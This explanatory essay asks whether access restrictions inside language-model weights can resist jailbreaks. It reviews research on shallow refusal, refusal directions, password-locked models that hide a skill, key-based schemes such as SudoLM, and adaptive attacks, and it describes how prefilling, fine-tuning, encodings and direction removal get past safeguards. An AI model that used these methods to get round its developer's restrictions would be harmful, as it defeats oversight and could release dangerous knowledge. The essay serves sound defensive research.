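# Can access restrictions in a language model's weights withstand jailbreaks?

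## What would it mean to restrict access inside a model's weights?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. A weight-level restriction is a limit on what a user can obtain that the developer builds into the weights, or into the choice of which weights are active, rather than only into filters around the model.

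Providers mostly restrict access from outside the model. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata observe in *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) that every request to one set of weights goes to the same model, so a provider that wants to treat two users differently has to reconfigure a filter or run a second model. Several research groups proposed alternatives in 2026, all motivated by the problem that some knowledge has both good and bad uses.

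An anonymous user and a virology laboratory with a verified identity and biosafety certificate might both ask a model which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, uses this question to show that harm can depend on who asks and why, which the wording does not reveal. Refusing to answer would deprive the laboratory of a useful tool, but answering everybody would let a patient attacker collect many innocuous answers and assemble them into something the model would have refused to give whole. Wybitul proposes that models refuse such questions by default and answer them for verified users, with an identity check (under $2 per user) for moderate risks and a biosafety certificate for high ones. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect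 only 0.85% of queries. However, the proposal ties real names to questions, and some countries offer no equivalent certificate.

### Weights, tokens and the single input

A model is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, software feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the weights hold knowledge of grammar, chemistry and cooking together, with no separate section labelled as virology.

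Researchers disagree about how far knowledge such as virology can be separated from the rest of a model, partly because they address different stages of its development. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts with finished models and argues that restricted knowledge is so entangled with general ability that dividing up the parameters is impractical. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes research models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters that were divided in this way. The researchers decided where restricted knowledge should go before the model had learned any, then steered what it learned from restricted texts towards removable modules during training.

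Software cuts the prompt, the text a model receives, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model's layers process these lists and produce a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, so the calculation runs about once for each token in the answer.

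A model usually receives a user's question in the same sequence of tokens as the provider's instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the system has fetched. If the provider inserts a sentence stating that the user is a certified virologist, the model receives it in the same form as an identical sentence typed by the anonymous user. Training can teach a model to give more weight to text in certain positions or between certain markers, but this is a learned tendency that the model's arithmetic does not guarantee.

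*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts language models with databases. SQL, the usual language for querying a database, once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by putting user input in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. A language model has no such slot. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, the instruction and the rest of the CV are both tokens to the model. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions planted in material it reads as if they came from its user. In a jailbreak, the user writes the instructions, aiming to make a model produce what its developer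 trained it to withhold.

Telephone networks once had a version of this problem. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that they carried commands to the switch on the same channel as callers' voices, so whistling could work as a command. In the 1980s, a signalling system fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. David C doubts that prompts will ever have an equally complete fix, and recommends safeguards that run outside the model and give the same result every time. Some designers of weight-level restrictions try to build a separate channel for the user's permissions into the model's own computation.

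### Identity, permission and enforcement

Computer security divides access control into three parts that are easily confused. Authentication establishes who is asking, authorisation determines what that person may have, and enforcement makes the decision hold when somebody tries to get around it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, picture a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses.

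For the virology laboratory, authentication means checking a credential, such as a password, a key or a logged-in account, that shows a user is authorised. Authorisation is an entry in the provider's records that allows the laboratory's account, but not anonymous ones, to receive detailed virology answers. Giving those answers is a privileged operation, meaning one available only to some users. Enforcement is whatever makes an anonymous request fail. A provider can authenticate and authorise users correctly but rely on a sentence asking the model to be careful for enforcement.

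Research on weight-level restrictions focuses on enforcement. Zhang and colleagues assume that authentication is secure, with no stolen credentials or impersonation, and Huang and Singh (2026) treat the identity service as trusted in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*. A thief with the laboratory's password would therefore defeat even a perfect version of either scheme. Enforcement also ends once an answer leaves the system. The laboratory could forward the answer to anyone, and Saltzer and Schroeder already found that computer systems able to control information after its release were rare and incomplete.

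The classic mechanism for enforcing access restrictions is the reference monitor, which security engineers usually trace to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Every access must pass through it, nobody under its control can alter it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that it must be small because ordinary use does not exercise the improper routes into a system, so a flaw there goes unnoticed until an attacker looks for it. The defence is to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is feasible for a short program but not for billions of weights.

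Saltzer and Schroeder also describe a hardware check that a user's program cannot alter. The processor holds a single bit, the privileged state bit, which is off whenever a user's program is running. The processor checks this bit at every attempt to change which region of memory a program may reach. If the bit is off, the processor blocks the change, whatever instructions the user's program contains.

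Three of their design principles carry over directly to language models:

- *Least privilege*: every user and every program should have only the permissions that the job requires. The virology laboratory gets virology, and does not get offensive cybersecurity as part of a general "trusted" status.
- *Fail-safe defaults*: the system refuses unless it finds a reason to permit. Huang and Singh's software accepts only a genuine true/false value from a trusted source, and it denies access if the value is missing, malformed or merely the word "true" typed as text.
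- *Open design*: security should rest on a key that is easy to protect, and not on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. A fair test is therefore an adaptive attack, which its designer builds with knowledge of the particular defence.

Practitioners have followed this advice unevenly. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become standard in the profession, while simplicity and checking every access had "failed to thrive".

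### Three questions to put to any scheme

The credential may arrive in the prompt, as with [a password that the model learns to recognise], or the service may attach it to the request from outside. In the virology example, the laboratory could type a code word before its question, or it could log in and let the provider's server mark the request. If the anonymous user writes "I work at a certified laboratory", a system that reads credentials from the prompt might treat that claim as a credential, while a server that checks the login record would not use it.

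A gate is the mechanism that determines whether the model may use its restricted pathway for a given request. The restricted pathway is the part of the model's computation that holds the reserved knowledge or skill. If the gate is learned, the network computes it from the input, as a result of training. An external gate is set by ordinary software outside the network, where the prompt cannot alter it.

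Huang and Singh's design shows how an external gate can reach inside a network. They work with mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and a learned component, the router, scores them and picks a few for each token. To the public experts they add a private set. Before the router picks, software adds a number *m* to each expert's score *z*:

*z* + *m*, where *m* = 0 for experts in the permitted set and *m* = −∞ for all others.

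The router cannot select an expert with a score of minus infinity, whatever the prompt has done to *z*. It chooses only among the experts the software has left available. For the anonymous user, the software excludes the whole private set before the question about surface proteins can influence the choice. An auditor can also verify the restriction easily by checking which experts ran, without having to judge whether an answer reveals too much. Across 96 requests that should have failed, Huang and Singh found that no private expert ran.

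Even when a user's credential comes from outside the model, the access decision can still depend on the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the service supplies the user's permission class. The system then measures how far the model's intermediate numbers lie from a reference point for that class, and it refuses or intervenes if the distance is too great. Because the prompt helps produce those numbers, an anonymous user who cannot change the account's label can still search for wording that brings the distance below the threshold.

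Access restrictions differ in whether the restricted knowledge is still in the running model. The cleanest arrangement uses two models. The developer trains the laboratory's model on the full collection and uses data filtering for the anonymous user's model, leaving the virology papers out of its training data. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models the gold standard, but note that every combination of permissions needs its own training run. At the other extreme, a model keeps all its virology active and has only learned to decline. Modular pretraining falls in between, because it puts the knowledge in a part of the model that the provider can switch off for one request and on for the next.

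A restricted model may still contain knowledge that its answers don't show, so Vanagas and colleagues test it at two points. They measure how often its answers are right, and they train small classifiers, called probes, to pick out the right answer from the model's internal state. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25%. If the anonymous user's model answers at 25% while a probe does much better, the restriction has hidden the virology rather than removed it. The masking gap, as they call it, is the difference between how close the answers come to chance and how close the best probe comes.

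Switching off a module does not guarantee that its knowledge is unavailable either. Huang and Singh claim only that the private experts do not run for an unauthorised request. The public experts and shared layers still run, and they may contain much of the same knowledge from their original training. If the public part learned about surface proteins from an encyclopaedia, the anonymous user can get that information even when the gate works as designed.

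### Three attackers

Whether a restriction holds also depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker is strongest when they have the weights, either because the developer published them or because they were easy to steal. They can then run the model on their own machine and delete any external gate. A developer could publish only the public part of the model and withhold the restricted module, but *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) argues that withholding parameters undermines the purpose of an open release.

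If a provider sells fine-tuning (further training on examples the customer chooses), an attacker may be able to use it to bring back suppressed knowledge without seeing the weights. Roland and colleagues imitate a modest attacker of this kind with 512 passages of restricted text, about half a million tokens. They expect that much more text would give some of the knowledge even to a model that had never seen it. With that much text, the attacker would be teaching the subject from scratch. Vanagas and colleagues exclude this attacker from their claims.

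Jailbreaks are attacks by a prompt-only attacker, who can only send requests and read the replies. This attacker could be the anonymous user in the virology example or anyone else with a browser, so this is the main case for a service that keeps its weights on its own servers. This attacker can still do a lot. Zhang and colleagues allow unlimited attempts. Huang and Singh also let the attacker adapt each prompt to the last reply, impersonate administrators, and exploit faulty permission data or leftovers from another user's request in the server's memory. Against an external gate, most of these methods amount to searching for a bug in ordinary software, whereas a learned gate takes the attacker's text as input by design.

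## Why do jailbreaks get past restrictions that a model has learned?

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text, including material on virology. In safety training, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. Safety training scores only the model's outputs, so a model that knows virology but refuses requests resembling the harmful ones in its training can score as well as a model that never learned virology. A separate technique, unlearning, aims to remove the knowledge itself.

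*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model without safety training can look almost as safe as one with it if someone else writes the first few words of each answer as a refusal. The researchers put 330 harmful requests to two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Without safety training, the models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests, respectively. The safety-trained versions did so for 0% and 2.1%. When the researchers began each answer from the models without safety training with the most effective refusal opening, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

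The knowledge also comes back too quickly for the model to be learning it from scratch. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. They counted answers that complied with harmful requests and did not check that every answer was correct, but six updates are very few for teaching a model eleven categories of misuse.

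### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails, one of which it calls *competing objectives*. A developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. Suppose the anonymous user presents the question about viral surface proteins as coursework. Helpfulness training pushes the model to answer, while safety training pushes it to refuse, and the wording can determine which it does. Access control makes this conflict stronger than in an ordinary chatbot, because the developer also has to train the model to answer that same question for the laboratory.

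The other reason is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may read a rare language or a text encoding well even though no safety example used it. If the anonymous user's question arrives in such a form, the model can understand and answer it without applying what it learned about refusing.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control with no attack, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in spring 2023. For each of 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety evaluations, at least one method worked on each model. On another 317 requests not used to design the attacks, the three best methods together succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones.

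The explanation has held up better, though it is still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training, so they could confirm it only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the causes of these failures as not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that succeed by combining techniques a model resists individually.

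Making a model larger does not obviously help it resist jailbreaks. Competing objectives come from what the developer trains for, which does not change with size, and mismatched generalisation can get worse. In tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read one of the encodings and mostly gave confused answers to requests written in it. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered about a third of the requests. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This also applies to any separate classifier that screens prompts or answers.

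### What refusal looks like inside the model

Qi and colleagues compared models' next-token probabilities with and without safety training, at every position in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so a safety-trained model that has got past the opening of a harmful answer continues much as the original model would. When the researchers supplied progressively longer openings of harmful answers, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

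One cause is that the example refusals people write for training refuse from the start, so they don't show the model how to stop a harmful answer it has begun. Later in training, when the developer scores the model's own answers, the model nearly always opens with a refusal, so it is almost never penalized for continuing a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training adjusts the weights according to a gradient, which measures how the model's predictions respond to small changes in each weight. Suppose the original model, given the start of a refusal, already assigns the next word a probability above 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of its prediction is then smaller than

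*C*√(2ε),

where *C* is a constant that limits how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. At a probability of 0.98, ε is 0.02 and the limit is 0.2*C*. The rest of the refusal has little left to teach, and the learning piles up on the words that start it. The proof needs probabilities close to 1, however. The researchers treat values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, and at 0.5 the limit is simply *C*, which is no reduction at all. The result therefore explains why learning should lean towards the opening better than it predicts by how much. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route, arguing that later tokens depend on longer stretches of context and that this dilutes the training signal.

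Newer training methods can extend the change further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as a standard one. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer, its average suppression score was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, also finds a change that persists through the whole output. Shallow refusal therefore results from common training methods, and developers can partly correct it. Deeper changes may not be enough on their own, because Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of an answer could redirect it even after a long refusal.

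Other research examines the model's internal state, the list of thousands of numbers that it computes for each token. A direction in that state is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and in each they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. When they removed this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. When they added more of it, the models refused harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. Only someone with the weights can change the internal state directly, but their preliminary analysis found that one class of jailbreak prompt reduces how much of this direction is present.

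Later studies found that refusal depends on more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several directions that control refusal independently, as well as cones of directions, in which any positive combination of certain basic directions has the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining dangerous requests and asking for missing information. The directions differed clearly between kinds, but strengthening any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. Removing the safety direction left about 30–50% of refusals in place for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.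 Even so, the part of the model that determines whether it refuses still looks small compared with the knowledge that refusal protects.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three open models represent a request's harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's text, and refusal mainly at the fixed markers that follow it. Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. Their detector, based on the harmfulness signal, performed about as well as a dedicated safety classifier. However, a measure of a question's harmfulness can't be used to give a laboratory access while denying it to an anonymous user who sends the same question.

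All these measurements come from open models, most of them small by current standards. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such evidence is consistent with shallow safety training in selected models but does not show that further training changes only style.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether any amount of suppression could be enough. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

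*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here *P* is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, *P*₋ is an ill-behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the initial weight of the ill-behaved component. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero, however small.
- The components stay distinguishable. On average, each further sentence drawn from *P*₋ adds at least β to the logarithm of the odds that the text came from *P*₋ and not from *P*₊, no matter how long the text already is.
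- After any prompt at all, the average score of *P*₋ is no better than some negative number γ.

If all three hold, then for any margin ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

The mechanism is ordinary updating on evidence. Suppose the ill-behaved component gives restricted virology information to anyone and starts with a weight of one in a million, and β is 5. Each hostile sentence then multiplies that component's odds by e⁵, or about 148.

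| Sentences in the prompt | Odds in favour of the restricted component | Its weight in the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 148 to 1,000,000 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 22,026 to 1,000,000 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 4 | 485 to 1 | 99.8% |

With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences, so four are enough. If the developer makes the behaviour another million times rarer, the formula gives 6.3, so seven are enough. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only 1.4 sentences to the bound. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer gives little protection because the prompt length grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

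Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training might even make a model easier to jailbreak. They estimated that β was five times larger in a safety-trained model than in its pretrained counterpart. If training cut α from one in a hundred to one in a million but raised β from 1 to 5, the prompt length that guarantees a jailbreak would fall from 8.3 sentences to 3.5.

Wolf and colleagues estimated ln 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for the Llama family. With ε at 0.1, these values put the bound between about one and seven sentences. In a test on Llama 2 13B chat, the behaviour shifted after roughly three sentences, as predicted from their fitted values. But nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers used a stand-in for *P*₋, a copy of the model with an adapter (a small set of extra weights) trained to show the bad behaviour. An attacker who can only send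 prompts has no access to the true component either. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists but does not establish how hard it is to find.

The behaviours in these tests were also attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which any model can express in a sentence. Restricted information requires knowledge. A prompt can bring out a component that answers virology questions confidently, but its answers will be wrong if the weights contain no knowledge of virology. If the scoring counts only correct restricted content as ill-behaved, such a model has no ill-behaved component of the kind the theorem requires. The scoring also covers one sentence at a time, so the result does not directly guarantee that a prompt can elicit a long and accurate laboratory protocol.

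Real prompts also have a maximum length. That hardly matters when four sentences are enough, but it would if the components were difficult to tell apart. With α still at one in a million and β at 0.001, the formula gives about 17,500 sentences, so the guarantee would not cover a service that accepted only a few thousand. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could serve as a guardrail. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about restrictions that only make an answer unlikely. It is less relevant to a design that actually keeps the restricted knowledge out of the computation.

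### Known attacks and adaptive attacks

A static evaluation runs a fixed collection of attacks against a defence. The designer can usually see the collection, or others like it, while building the defence, so a good score may show only that the defence handles those particular attacks. A real attacker can switch to others. In an early example, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, probably because its developer had trained it to, but other methods got through on all 32 requests.

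When re-evaluated in 2025 and 2026, defences with low attack success rates in static tests generally did much worse against adaptive attacks. These re-evaluations include *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026).

An adaptive test can also mislead if the attack is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports an attempted adaptive attack in which the automated attacker never received a useful signal about which of its candidates were better. The attack failed, but the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. A failed attack supports a defence only if there is some reason to think the attack was competent, such as its success against comparable defences.

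### What a learned gate inherits

A learned gate has the same weaknesses as a learned refusal. The developer has to train it to open for the laboratory and stay shut for the anonymous user, and a finite set of training examples cannot cover every language, format and false claim of authority. If the gate works mainly by changing the first words of the answer, or through a small internal signal that the prompt can influence, the restricted pathway behind it remains available to a jailbreak.

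This argument is an analogy, since most of the evidence concerns refusal of harmful requests, not permissions. A gate that depends on a long random password might resist jailbreaks better, because a password leaves less room for persuasion than a judgement about harm. Researchers have tested password locks directly. To make a convincing case, designers would still need to test their specific gate against adaptive attacks and measure whether the restricted knowledge was active when access should have been denied.

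Defenders can reply that a restriction can be worth having even if some attacks get past it. In the 2026 tests of prompt-injection defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Even the strongest adaptive attacks therefore failed more than half the time on average. Someone with a passing curiosity may give up after a few refusals, and a provider can notice a persistent attacker's failed attempts. An attacker who assembles a dangerous answer from many innocuous ones also has to succeed many times.

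How useful this is depends on whether attacks can be reused. If every question needs its own jailbreak, an attacker has to do new work for each answer. But Wei and colleagues note that jailbreaks can often be built without reference to the particular request, and people were already sharing them on public websites in 2023. One skilled person can then do the work and everybody else can copy the result. A success rate alone doesn't show whether a jailbreak can be reused. For a restriction on virology, it would help more to know how much work the first success took, how many other questions the same method then worked on, and how quickly the provider could block it.

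## Can a model check a password given in the prompt?

The simplest access restriction a model can learn is a password. The developer trains the model to use some of its knowledge when a particular string appears in the prompt and to withhold it otherwise. The knowledge stays in the running model either way, so whether the restriction holds depends on how reliably the model has learned to withhold it when the string is absent.

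### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study when fine-tuning reveals a hidden skill, not to control access. Developers test new models for dangerous skills, and a test can miss a skill that a model has but does not show. The researchers hid skills in the models themselves so that they would know what there was to find.

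For programming problems, they made a locked model in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Deepseek-7B-Coder, an open model that is good at programming, on solutions written by GPT-4. This gave them a strong model.
2. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong one. This gave them a weak model that attempts the problems but solves far fewer.
3. They collected answers from both. They put the password before and after each problem that went with a strong answer, and left it off each problem that went with a weak one.
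4. They trained another copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder on the two sets together.

The locked model programs well when the prompt contains the password and otherwise imitates the weak model rather than refusing. An anonymous user would get a poor answer with no sign that the model could do better, so a developer building a real service would probably train it to refuse instead.

Fine-tuning removed the lock very easily. On programming, mathematics and finding faults in code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model less than a full solution. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked different subjects behind different passwords, and found that fine-tuning on good answers in one subject often unlocked the others.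 A provider that puts virology and cybersecurity behind separate passwords therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on one leaves the other locked.

An attacker without good demonstrations can sometimes unlock the model if they have a way to mark answers right or wrong. The researchers rewarded the locked model for correct answers and recovered most of its skill at programming and finding faults. This worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was trained to imitate Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that its imitator seldom finds a good solution to reward. Very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the amount was still small.

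All of these attacks change the weights, which an attacker who can only send prompts cannot do. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist jailbreaks and consider them a poor fit for testing jailbreaks. Their results show that the hidden skill is easy to recover by changing the weights, but they don't include a success rate for prompt-only attacks.

### SudoLM and its key

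*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a password to control access. It is named after a Unix command that lets a user act with an administrator's powers. The key is a string of 10 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, which looks like gibberish in several languages. An authorised user places it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. When the researchers put the key in the user's message instead, the model treated it as foreign text and tried to translate it.

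They train the model with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For a restricted question *x* that arrives with the key λ, a detailed answer *y*₊ is preferred and a refusal *y*₋ is rejected. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ( β log [*f*(*y*₊ | λ, *x*) / *f*₀(*y*₊ | λ, *x*)] − β log [*f*(*y*₋ | λ, *x*) / *f*₀(*y*₋ | λ, *x*)] )

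Here *f* is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, *f*₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before this training began, and β sets how strongly a change counts. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log ½, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the detailed answer ten times as likely and the refusal one-tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

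For an unrestricted question, the loss has the same form without λ, and the helpful answer is again preferred. For a restricted question without the key, the refusal is preferred instead. The restriction depends on this last case. Liu and colleagues describe it in words, but their printed objective has terms only for the other two cases.

The researchers tested the method on two kinds of knowledge. The first was medicine as a whole, for which they used about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum, with a fifth held back for testing. The second was narrower, covering 200 fictitious authors from an existing collection with 20 questions about each. Because these authors are invented, a model can know the answers only from being trained on them. The researchers trained their models on all 200 authors and then restricted access to the answers about 20 of them.

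With Llama-3-8B, the F1 score was 99.83 for medicine and 97.06 for the authors. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's detailed answers that were to permitted questions, and recall, the share of permitted questions that it answered in detail. A score of 100 would mean that the model answered every permitted question in detail and no others.

The score for the authors is less impressive than it looks, because a model with no restriction at all gets 95.24. The test has roughly ten permitted questions for every forbidden one, so a model that answers everything is right most of the time. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out the number of mistakes:

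| Model | F1 | Restricted questions answered without the key (of 400) | Permitted questions refused (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 95.24 | 400 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97.84 | about 69 | about 103 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.97 | about 5 | about 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.06 | about 43 | about 188 |

Llama-3-8B thus answered about one in nine of the restricted author questions for a user who had no key and was not attempting a jailbreak. The same calculation for medicine gives about one in 200. Learning to recognise a whole field seems much easier than learning to recognise 20 people among 200, so a provider may struggle to withhold a few virology topics while releasing the rest.

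Llama-3-8B's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only slightly after the medical training, from 65.2 to 63.9. When given the key, the model answered medical questions roughly as well as one fine-tuned on them without the restriction.

### Wrong keys

To test robustness, Liu and colleagues tried 10 random wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), and every model refused every restricted question. They conclude that only an exact match unlocks the model. They report no jailbreaks.

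Testing thirty random keys isn't enough to show that the key must match exactly. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the chance that a random 10-token key has even one correct token in the right place is about 1 in 12,800. The test almost certainly included no near misses, so it doesn't show whether nine correct tokens out of ten would be enough. Oddly, Llama-3-8B refused every author question when given a wrong key but answered about 43 of them when given none. The wrong-key test may have used fewer questions, or gibberish may itself make the model more likely to refuse.

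### Guessing, leaking and bypassing

A password can fail because an attacker guesses it, an authorised person leaks or shares it, or an attacker gets the restricted answer without it.

Guessing is hopeless if the model really does require the whole key. With 128,000 choices for each of 10 tokens, the number of possible keys is

128,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁵¹

An attacker who tried a billion keys a second for a hundred years would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ attempts and have less than a 1 in 10³² chance of success. But if the model gave some sign that a key was partly correct, the attacker could find the key one token at a time, in at most 10 × 128,000, or 1.28 million, attempts.

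A more ordinary danger is that someone leaks the key. SudoLM uses one fixed key for all authorised users. If one member of the virology laboratory posts it online, anyone can use it, and the provider can't cancel that member's access without cancelling everybody's. Changing the key requires more training. Liu and colleagues list the fixed key and the single level of privilege among SudoLM's limitations, and call for strict key management. They suggest adding several keys in future, which would help with different levels of access, but each key would still be just as easy to forward.

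Bypassing has nothing to do with the length of the key. Suppose that one jailbreak attempt in a hundred gets a restricted answer from a model that has seen no key, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. After 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This calculation does not depend on the number of possible keys. Doubling the key length to 20 tokens would raise that number to about 10¹⁰² but leave the 63% unchanged.

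In SudoLM, the model can compute the restricted answer without the key and has only learned to refuse when the key is missing, so it could share the weaknesses of ordinary refusals. In a comparison made for a separate system called Locket, prompt attacks on password locks succeeded in 12% to 97% of attempts. An encrypted file, by contrast, is unreadable without the key because the calculation that recovers the text uses the key. Permutation keys are meant to stop a model from computing the restricted answer without the key.

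### Making the lock harder to pick

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, strengthened the password lock with circuit breaking. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, while circuit breaking targets the model's internal state. Further training pushes that state away from its usual pattern whenever the model begins to process material the developer wants to block, and keeps it close to that pattern for everything else. The model's output then becomes incoherent, even if a prompt has got it to start answering. With the password lock, this disruption applies when the password is missing.

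On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the hidden skill from both ordinary password-locked models and those with circuit breaking. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal state while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the model with circuit breaking.

One plausible reason is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which the model may still get right when its internal state is badly disturbed, while a working program needs many correct steps in a row. If so, a long laboratory protocol would be better protected than a short fact about a virus. The restriction would then offer some protection against an attacker who wants a whole protocol in one answer, but less against one who collects short facts and puts them together.

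Like Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment, this one tested ways to find hidden skills. Where prompts failed, they may have been too weak. The experiment is still better evidence than a test with wrong passwords, because the researchers were trying to get the skill out without the password.

### A signal the user cannot write

A service can restrict access without giving users a secret string. In *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), the user logs in and types an ordinary question. A small language model then rewrites the question, choosing slightly different words for authorised and unauthorised users, and the main model learns to answer questions in the authorised wording and refuse the others.

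To create the two styles, the researchers leave the most common words alone and randomly divide the tokens for rarer words into two halves, *A* and *B*. When the software rewrites an authorised user's question, it subtracts 10 from the score of every token in *B*. This divides the odds of each *B* token, relative to the tokens left alone, by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the rewritten question consists almost entirely of common words and tokens from *A*. For an unauthorised user's question, the software lowers the scores of the tokens in *A* instead. A rewritten question might contain "essential" for one user and "necessary" for the other.

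Leaking and guessing matter much less here. An anonymous user who knew every word in *A* could use them in a question, but the software would rewrite it in the unauthorised style before the main model received it. A stolen login would still work. The credential therefore comes from outside the prompt, but the gate is still learned and has to detect a faint pattern in the wording.

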